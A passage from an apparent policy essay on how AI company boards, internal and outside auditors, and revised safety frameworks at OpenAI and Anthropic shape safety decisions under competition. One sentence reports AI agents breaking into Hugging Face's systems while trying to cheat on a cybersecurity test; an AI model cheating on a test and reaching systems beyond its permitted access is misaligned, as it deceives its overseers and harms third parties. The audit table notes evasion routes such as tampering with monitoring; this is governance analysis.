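There is a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. An unsafe move advanced a player one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe. In a later, unplanned analysis, players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and there were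 signs that falling behind had the same effect. If directors behave like these players, news about a competitor could influence them more than an auditor's new risk estimate. However, the players were not directors and risked only their own winnings.

### Work that nobody can measure

A board might want safety and still not get it, because of how it rewards its executives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It starts with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach what was in the test.

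Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof uses the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the work is careful. An hour spent on either speed or care is equally tiring. If the owner pays any bonus for punctuality, only the hours spent on speed earn the builder extra money, so the builder spends no time on care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worthless. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee and rely on the work the builder will do willingly without a bonus.

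An AI company can't count the accidents it has prevented the way it can track revenue, users and launch dates. An executive whose bonus depends on growth will tend to give safety whatever time is left. An audit helps by making some safety work measurable, but managers may then concentrate on what the auditors look at, and record findings as closed without fixing the underlying problems.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the measurable tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the unmeasurable ones in another, with weaker incentives. A safety team on fixed salaries with no launch bonus would be an example. Someone senior would still have to choose between that team and the people who want to launch. The model also assumes that the employer wants both tasks done, and it leaves out competitors and harm to outsiders. It can explain why a board that wants safety gets too little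 of it, but not why a board would refuse it.

### What chief executives keep from strict boards

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) shows how the usual advice for a weak board, to make it more independent, can backfire. In the paper's model, the board advises the chief executive and can also overrule them. The chief executive often has information the board lacks and can choose whether to share it.

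A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice, and the board makes a better decision if it intervenes. But a well-informed board also intervenes more often. The chief executive therefore shares the information only if those benefits exceed the added chance of being overruled, multiplied by how much the chief executive values control.

A more independent board intervenes more readily, so the chief executive tells the board everything until its independence passes a certain threshold, and tells it nothing after that. The threshold is lower for a chief executive who cares more about control. Shareholders may reasonably choose a less independent board than they would otherwise want, so that the chief executive keeps informing it.

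This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix AI companies just by appointing tougher directors. Internal audit is a partial answer, since auditors can tell the board facts that the chief executive did not volunteer. Adams and Ferreira suggest another, which is to separate the directors who advise from those who oversee, as some European countries do with two-tier boards. An audit committee partly separates these roles within a single board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also appears to be an oversight body, although the Foundation's board and the company's overlap.

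In this model, the chief executive can stay silent without legal penalty, and there are no auditors or whistleblowers. The board wants what shareholders want, so even if it learned everything, it would have no reason to give up profit to protect anyone else.

### What could tip a board towards safety

Defenders of boards can reply that an accident would cost the company more than is assumed in these arguments. In the invented example, the board acts once the company stands to lose more than $133 billion. If damages came to $50 billion, an $83 billion fall in the value of its shares would bring the loss to that level. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is a fall of about 4%, less than half the 9% that Alphabet's shares fell over Bard's mistakes. Another respondent in the study of 272 experts thought the public and regulatory backlash would make developers want to avoid an "AI Three Mile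 Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.

The delay may also be cheaper than people assume. $2 billion is about 11 days' sales at the $16.8 billion that thezvi gives for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the company would keep selling its existing models while it fixed the new one. But such a high valuation rests partly on the hope that the company will stay ahead, so losing the lead could cost it far more than the missed sales. The company's reputation is also at risk only if people can trace the accident to it.

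Large customers are another source of pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Two customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A customer that size can insist on better safeguards, or on keeping a risky feature, as the large customers did in the earlier cyber filter example.

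*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that competition encourages companies to prevent many common types of accident, because safer products are often better products, but that companies neglect rare catastrophes. This seems right, since a bank will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files but gets very little from a filter that blocks a stranger's questions about pathogens.

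Directors may also care about other people. In the invented example, they would accept the fix if they valued a dollar of harm to outsiders at only about 9 cents of the company's money. If a competitor's lead raised the cost of delay to $10 billion, they would have to value that dollar at about 65 cents. Good intentions can also give a director a reason to cut safety, because a director who fears a more reckless competitor has a high e in the race model.

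A company can write such values into its constitution, as public benefit corporations do, and OpenAI has gone further. It agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that on safety matters its directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Even Not For Private Gain calls this a critical requirement. Only the charity can appoint or remove those directors, according to Delaware News (2025), so investors can't vote them out for being too careful.

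The decision rule does not describe directors who obey this clause, because they should count all of the harm and ignore the lost profit. But a director who thinks OpenAI must stay ahead to fulfil its mission can count a lost lead as harm to the mission, and so reach the same decision as a director who cares about profit.

Anthropic relies more on its founders. They will largely control the company through a special share, thezvi reports, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run, according to the L.A. Times, so they can't force the founders to prioritize either profit or caution. Anthropic does not promise in its prospectus that the founders will put safety ahead of other spending. According to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic tells investors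 that the returns on safety work are unclear and that it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff.

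## The case for outside auditors, and the doubts about them

A board can overrule its internal auditors in private. The directors in the cyber filter example did so, and the company's customers had no way of finding out. Supporters of outside audits want people who don't work for the company to check its safety claims and publish their conclusions. Customers, investors, insurers and governments could then respond if the board did nothing.

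The companies now accept outside auditing in principle. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two others signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They left open who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and who can read the findings.

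### Why audit a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed detailed answers eight months earlier. Miles Brundage, the lead author, advised OpenAI on policy until October 2024 and then founded AVERI, a non-profit that is developing standards for audits of AI companies. He recalled in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that the companies were working out the norms themselves and that nobody was forcing them to use outside experts. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if the proposal succeeded.

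Under the proposal, auditors would verify what a company claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both jobs require information the company does not publish. Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit can reassure outsiders on its own, because the audit team is still part of the company.

Most outside evaluators today concentrate on AI models and pay much less attention to the companies that build them. A correct result about one model can still give people the wrong idea about a company, for four reasons:

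- The company has other models. Auditors may pass the famous chatbot and never see a riskier version that only staff or one large customer can use.
- Settings change. A week after the audit, the company might give the same model a new tool or loosen one of its filters.
- Safe parts can add up to an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help someone who splits the task across several.
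- Security is uneven. The public service may be hard to attack while the training systems are easy to break into.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 supports the case for auditing more than the products on sale. OpenAI's agents broke in while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An audit limited to products on sale would not have covered that test.

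The auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware, which could reveal a large unannounced training run. They would study how the company makes safety decisions by reading release checklists and records of decisions, and by asking who was responsible and what incentives the writers of a safety document had.

There is some evidence that outside scrutiny leads developers to fix their models. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found faults that developers then fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues, who describe these evaluations, report how the developers responded, not how their boards did. Fixing a fault before launch may also cost very little, so these cases are weak evidence of how a board would act when a finding meant an expensive delay.

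### What each level of audit can establish

"Independently audited" could mean three weeks of testing or several years of continuous access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. A level describes how confident the auditors can be in their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could find with great confidence that the safeguards are very poor.

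| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors can use | What they might conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; staff who ignore written policy; hidden systems |
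| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Logs, safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments, models with safeguards removed | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
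| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; sabotaged chips |

At the two lower levels, auditors assume the company is honest. They can catch mistakes and, at AAL-2, sloppy practice, but they would probably miss a determined fraud. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

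In the cyber filter example, auditors at AAL-1 could attack the retrained filter themselves and might break it. If they failed, they would probably accept the safety team's folder of good results and never learn that those results were for an older version. At AAL-2 they have to confirm that the system they examine is the one customers use, so they should find the mismatch. But they could still miss it if they sampled a different safeguard.

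### Holding a company to its own safety framework

A compliance review is a narrower kind of audit, in which an independent outsider assesses only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues (2025) make the case for such reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They discuss who could conduct them, what the reviewer could disclose, and how a breach could affect the company's decisions about developing and releasing models. Anthropic and the technology company G42 had already committed to commissioning these reviews.

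A compliance review is easier to defend to an annoyed executive than a general judgement about safety. In the cyber filter example, staff had skipped a test the framework required, so management could argue that the risk was small but not that the company had followed the framework.

The weakness of a compliance review is that the company writes the framework it is judged against. If the framework had required only "appropriate testing", the reviewer might have had to pass the same launch. A company that expects to fail can also rewrite its framework before the review. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks.

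An adequacy review needs a standard that the company didn't set itself. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing regulation contains few such standards. It mostly requires companies to have a safety policy and leaves much of the content to them. Compliance reviews are a more practical place to start, but someone has to track changes to the policy, since a company could weaken its promises and still pass every review.

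### What makes an outside auditor independent

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator's organisation, and that organisation should have no other significant business with these companies and accept no reward that depends on its findings.

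The condition on ownership stops a company from replacing the people who write an unwelcome report. Evaluators owned by the company would be in much the same position as its internal auditors, who cannot take a finding further than the board.

An evaluator might soften a finding to protect a much larger consulting contract with the company, even if nobody there mentions the contract. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide points out. It would therefore struggle to meet a condition that evaluators have no other business with the company they evaluate.

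The ban on contingent pay prevents a company from buying a good result, but auditors may still hope for next year's contract or fear losing their access. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a specialist in frontier AI could stay below that, because it would have so few possible clients. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes one option, a pooled fund. A trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat, discussed in a later section, tested a change of this kind.

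An auditor who meets all these conditions can still fail for lack of access. In October 2026 METR proposed a method for working out the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wants evaluators who run experiments to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. This would prevent a company from choosing the evidence that evaluators see and then accurately reporting that they found nothing wrong with it.

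Interviews need similar protection. METR interviews employees when it investigates incidents, according to Tom's Guide. If the company picks the employees, or a manager sits in, an engineer who knows about a faulty filter may not be interviewed or may be afraid to mention it. Mother Jones complains that OpenAI kept the right to choose interviewees in some of the agreements it signed in November.

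Staff may also be afraid to talk, even in private. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, evaluators there may find it harder to get frank answers. A written rule about what employees may tell evaluators would help both sides.

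### Why the findings have to be public

An outside auditor who reports only to the board has the same weakness as an internal one, because the directors can read the report and take no action. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and the relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair.

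The decision rule from the previous section shows what publication could add. Let R be what the company would lose if people learned that it had refused the auditor's recommendation, for instance through lost customers, dearer insurance or a lower share price. A selfish board now follows the recommendation if

Δp × L × s + R > C

In the invented example, the fix saved the company $0.75 billion on average and the delay cost $2 billion, so the board refused. The board would agree to the fix if R were more than $1.25 billion, which is a fall in value of about 0.06% for a company worth $2 trillion. If a competitor's lead raised the cost of the delay to $10 billion, R would have to be more than $9.25 billion, or nearly 0.5%.

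Publishing an audit finding could matter a lot, because even a small fall in the share price could be enough to change a board's decision. But the price may barely move, because investors may not care about a technical finding on a filter that has never visibly failed. Publication works best if someone with power over the company, such as a large customer or an insurer, reads and understands the report.

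Disclosing a weakness before it is fixed would also help attackers. The proposal lets companies correct factual errors and fix problems before the auditors publish. The publication date then gives the board a deadline, which the internal auditors in the cyber filter example could not impose.

Companies will want to remove some details from audit reports, often for good reasons. Readers who can't tell that something is missing will trust the report too much, so auditors should be free to say that the company made them cut something. Ideally they would also explain how the cut affects their conclusion. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows this, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

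A published certificate could also make it easier to notice when a remedy has lapsed. It would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings, and would stop being valid when they changed. In the cyber filter example, retraining the filter would have put the certificate in doubt immediately.

### Who audits the auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit that would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work. A government would have the final say on the standards. The body could repeat an audit, with the same access the auditor had, to check the result, and it could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

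They also try to keep overseers from being too close to the people they oversee. Many of the body's board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single government controlled the body.

Auditors may also need some legal protection. They are much smaller than the companies they check, and might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. A company could also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. The proposal favours narrow protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as the auditor or the developer remains liable for harm.

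All this depends on a body that does not yet exist and would probably require legislation to create. Until it exists, the pressure on auditors has to come from customers, investors, insurers and the companies themselves. The proposal is much stronger on how a mature system would work than on how to keep auditors honest in the meantime.

### The doubt that audits will become a ritual

Some critics think that audits of this kind will mostly make AI companies look responsible. The company chooses the auditor, grants it access and decides whether to invite it back. Even without a bribe, evaluators who want to keep doing useful work have a strong reason to save their objections for the worst problems, and after a few years they may get used to what they see.

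METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment covering several companies, that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and calls for clearer disclosure standards. Each of these choices is reasonable by itself, but together they suggest how even a careful non-profit can end up publishing a somewhat kinder report than it otherwise might have.

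The companies have also bargained over publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a few days later. Yet both were still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its talks, but it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI says it is not seeking the right to approve the full text.

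Even an honest auditor may not know how to tell whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex. If so, auditors will tend to check what they can, such as whether the company filled in the right forms, and the public will hear that the company passed.

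Brundage and colleagues present audits partly as a way to encourage investment and adoption, and argue that companies that pass will have an advantage over competitors. To a sceptic, this means that a weak audit will do harm by speeding up the race between AI companies. The LessWrong essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* accuses evaluators of helping the companies' public relations in practice, whatever they hope to achieve later.

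Some people who hold this view want governments to oversee safety instead. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Liability is another option, because a court can make a company pay whether or not its auditor was satisfied. Others would halt the most dangerous work, since even a perfectly accurate audit doesn't help much if nobody knows how to build the system safely.

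On 8 October, Bengio also urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. This could make embedded evaluation harder, because evaluators depend on employees who notice problems and are willing to discuss them. If all of those employees left, evaluators would have fewer people inside to ask. But people who have left may find it easier to speak, at least about what they saw while they were there.

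Defenders of audits can answer that the alternatives need auditors too. A court needs to know what the company did and what its directors had heard, and an audit report is good evidence of both. A government that ordered a halt would have to check that companies had stopped, which is much the same task as confirming at AAL-4 that nobody has carried out a secret training run. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that if working evaluators already exist, lawmakers only need to make their use compulsory, which is easier than creating a system from nothing.

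Audits and stricter measures are therefore compatible, and Bengio is a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, though not every co-author endorsed every claim in it. The paper also proposes that private auditors work under public supervision, so it would not leave the companies alone. The danger is that governments will accept weak voluntary audits as a reason not to legislate, or give companies something valuable in return for them. Brundage and colleagues warn against such a trade, in which developers would get broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people.

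The reply is less convincing about the present. Future laws may make good use of today's evaluators, but companies can still use the evaluators' names in the meantime. An auditor who can't publish freely or choose whom to interview should probably refuse to let the company describe the work as an independent audit.

### The doubt that audits will leak secrets and empower a few groups

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, objects for nearly the opposite reasons. In a post on 13 September 2026, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending METR is independent", citing its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. He also objected to the same evaluators policing competitors that are not at the frontier.

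A few organisations with similar backgrounds and fears could cause a serious problem if they decided what counts as dangerous. Nobody would have elected them, and they could impose their theory of AI risk on companies that reject it. A competitor of Anthropic might also worry that evaluators with friends at Anthropic would judge the competitor more harshly or pass on what they learned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to AFP.

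Nadella supports outside audits but is concerned about who holds the power. In October he called for independent audits of AI systems and told businesses not to rely only on assurances from the people who make the models, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*.

Sacks goes further, arguing that the companies already have good reasons to be careful. They face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI are frightened by what they see, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that making the products safe is "first and foremost" the companies' job.

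He also fears delay. In August 2026 he called a proposed regulator that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues, and predicted that China would win as a result, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He was criticising an official regulator, but his objection would also apply to private auditors if a company had to wait for an audit before each launch. Major releases are about 110 days apart, so a three-week audit would take up about a fifth of that time.

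The companies themselves worry that embedded evaluators might take valuable methods to a competitor, and a company hoping to go public has a lot to lose. Reuters's sources described two precautions under discussion: employees would observe the evaluators as they work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. Another source explained that the companies' secrets often overlap with the facts needed to judge a risk, which leads to arguments about redactions.

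The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessments as a complement to companies' own, to be used "where appropriate". These assessments can confirm a safety claim, add an independent method or supply expertise that the company lacks. On this view, the company remains the main judge of its own safety and calls in specialists when it thinks they would help.

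METR replied to Sacks that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This doesn't fully answer his complaint, which was about investors and staff, because people can share a company's outlook without receiving its money. Brundage and colleagues offer a better answer by proposing a public register of auditors' financial interests and affiliations, a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the companies they audit. They would also widen the field of auditors to include accounting firms, security testers and academics. Experts are scarce enough that former company employees might still have to help, but in narrow technical roles.

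If Sacks distrusts METR, he should want someone to inspect its work and discipline it for bias, but he calls the idea of a supervisory body "regulatory capture". Competition among many auditors might discipline them instead, but it could equally let a company shop around for the most lenient one.

The argument from liability is stronger for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes because, as Shavell showed, a company has too little reason to prevent harm greater than it could pay for. If the companies do slow down voluntarily, outsiders will still want a way to confirm it.

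The largest companies should be able to afford an audit easily. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost Anthropic about eight minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It could be a burden for a much smaller developer, which supports Sacks's point about companies behind the frontier. Delaying a launch costs more, but not every audit requires a delay. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes, much as Gomez and colleagues suggest for internal audit. Releases and serious incidents would still trigger separate reviews, which could cause delays if the auditors found problems.

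Other industries have ways to protect secrets during inspections. Companies planning a merger let small teams study confidential documents and keep those teams apart from people who could exploit the information. An AI company could have auditors work on its premises, using its secured devices, and could divide the most sensitive material among several people. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a technical method that lets both sides protect their secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

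The precautions that Reuters describes would make evaluators less independent. If an employee observed them at all times, an engineer could not tell them privately about a faulty filter. Forbidding evaluators to work for two companies at once would make a small organisation more dependent on a single client, and would make it harder to compare safety practices across the industry. A ban on discussing one company's methods with another, backed by heavy penalties, would protect secrets with less damage to independence.

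The Frontier Model Forum's approach makes sense when a company wants help, for example with testing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. It is much less useful when executives or directors would rather not know the results, because they can decide that an outside assessment is inappropriate.

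## Has competition changed safety decisions at AI companies?

In the race model, a company takes fewer precautions when a competitor is close behind. If real companies behave this way, we would expect them to loosen their safety frameworks as competition grows. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted this in February 2024. The researcher thought voluntary rules would work only until companies came close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would outweigh the rules.

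OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their frameworks to refer to competitors. But OpenAI has also twice stopped training its most capable models without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

### OpenAI's exception for less careful competitors

OpenAI described its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as "a living document", so changes were to be expected. It made a disputed one in April 2025, when it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

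OpenAI said it would make this adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a competitor already sells a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents fewer attacks, because attackers can use the competitor's instead. A very strict filter might then annoy honest customers and protect hardly anyone.

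However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable and how much extra risk is meaningful. If every company adopted the same clause, each could set its safeguards just above those of the least careful company, and an attacker would have several weakly protected models to choose from instead of one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least find out if it uses the clause.

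OpenAI did not mention the board in its announcement, which leaves final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership".

The same update removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political disinformation, from OpenAI's framework. The company now prioritized dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. This looks more like a decision about scope than a response to a competitor, although having fewer required tests also makes it easier to release a model quickly.

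When it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said it included practices that went beyond what the law requires. A competitor's behaviour could probably affect these extra practices most, since no regulator would object if OpenAI relaxed them. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version, this time in response to its own failures.

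### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more dangerous. (They are unrelated to the assurance levels proposed for auditors.) In September 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know in advance what to look for next. Obsolete reports that the definition was supposed to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is nearing a dangerous capability.

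In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, without publishing the ASL-4 tests its 2023 policy had promised. A spokesperson called that policy "outdated" and said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the thresholds were high-level and the promised tests were still missing. Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

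By Anthropic's account, the company changed the rule about seven months before the launch that drew attention to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in May 2025, so the board may have been less independent than the company had planned.

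### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. The new version also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding security standard, RAND Security Level 4, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes rules on outside review of the Risk Reports. The public therefore gets more information about the danger, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop if the danger is too great.

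Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One of its executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The chief executive of Google DeepMind has also expressed doubts about whether one company can slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic's rules required the directors to approve this change too. One director defended it publicly, writing that the new system allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The change is the clearest case so far of a frontier AI company's board loosening a safety rule partly because of competition. But nobody has reported that an auditor or a safety team had told the directors of a particular failing, so it is not a case of a board ignoring an audit finding.

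According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much, and that Anthropic would now make some effort on safety only where it didn't seriously interfere with its business. Anthropic could have made its original promise conditional on other companies doing the same, but it added that condition only when keeping the promise might hurt its business.

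Anthropic has kept revising the policy. The version in force from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### Three explanations for a looser rule

A company might loosen a safety rule because the rule threatens its sales, because it has learned more about the risk, or because the first version was impossible to follow. The published changes compare as follows.

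| Change | Earlier rule | New rule | Who approved it | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No stated exception for competitors' releases | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Not stated | Shifts in what other developers do |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Define ASL-4, including warning-sign tests, by the time a model reaches ASL-3 | ASLs describe sets of safeguards; later policy has only high-level thresholds for ASL-4 | The board, under company rules | The 2023 text was outdated |
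| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Risk Reports, a roadmap and recommendations to the industry | The board, under company rules | Competition, weak regulation and lessons from experience |

If a company changes a safety rule because of commercial pressure, it will tend to do so shortly before a launch that the rule would have delayed. It will also loosen the burdensome rules and keep the ones that are easy to follow. If the company changes a rule because it has learned something, it should be able to point to a result it didn't have when it wrote the rule, and new results should sometimes make its rules stricter. If the original rule was unworkable, staff should have struggled to follow it even when no launch depended on it, and the company should replace it with a rule that does the same job.

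The ASL-4 change fits the third explanation fairly well. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write tests for dangers in models that nobody had built, which may have been too hard. It also applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them, which a company that cared only about sales probably would not have done. But the replacement was not equivalent to the promised tests. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, and outsiders could have checked this more easily if it had published the warning-sign tests.

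All three explanations have some support in the case of the pause promise. Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years' experience had taught it a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The director's remark about the mast suggests that an automatic pause was too rigid. But a promise of this kind is meant to stop a company changing its mind when it matters, so rigidity is a strange objection to it. Competition is the reason Anthropic has stated most plainly, and it would be odd to doubt such an unflattering explanation.

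Directors who cite competition may be worried about revenue, or about a more reckless company taking the lead. According to GovAI, Anthropic says that falling behind would be bad for safety. Anthropic's private board minutes might show which of these worries its directors discussed.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise can be tested without the board's minutes. If it dropped the promise only because its competitors had not made one, it should restore it when they do, or when a law binds all of them. If it then found a new reason not to, a commercial motive would look much more likely.

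### Faster tests and late safety reports

Competition can also lead companies to keep a rule but spend less time on the tests it requires. By April 2025, OpenAI's testing time had shrunk from months to days, according to a *Financial Times* report that Obsolete cites. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

OpenAI attributes the change to improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and to building automated tests that can keep up. It still has experts examine some models in depth to check that the automated tests measure the right things. This could explain part of the change, because a small update to a model that staff have already tested needs less work than a new model, and software can repeat thousands of test questions overnight.

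The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how careful a company is. It would be more useful to know how many serious faults short tests miss that longer ones would have caught, and whether the company sets the launch date before or after seeing the results. OpenAI's critics would have a strong case if managers had fixed the date first and given testers whatever time was left.

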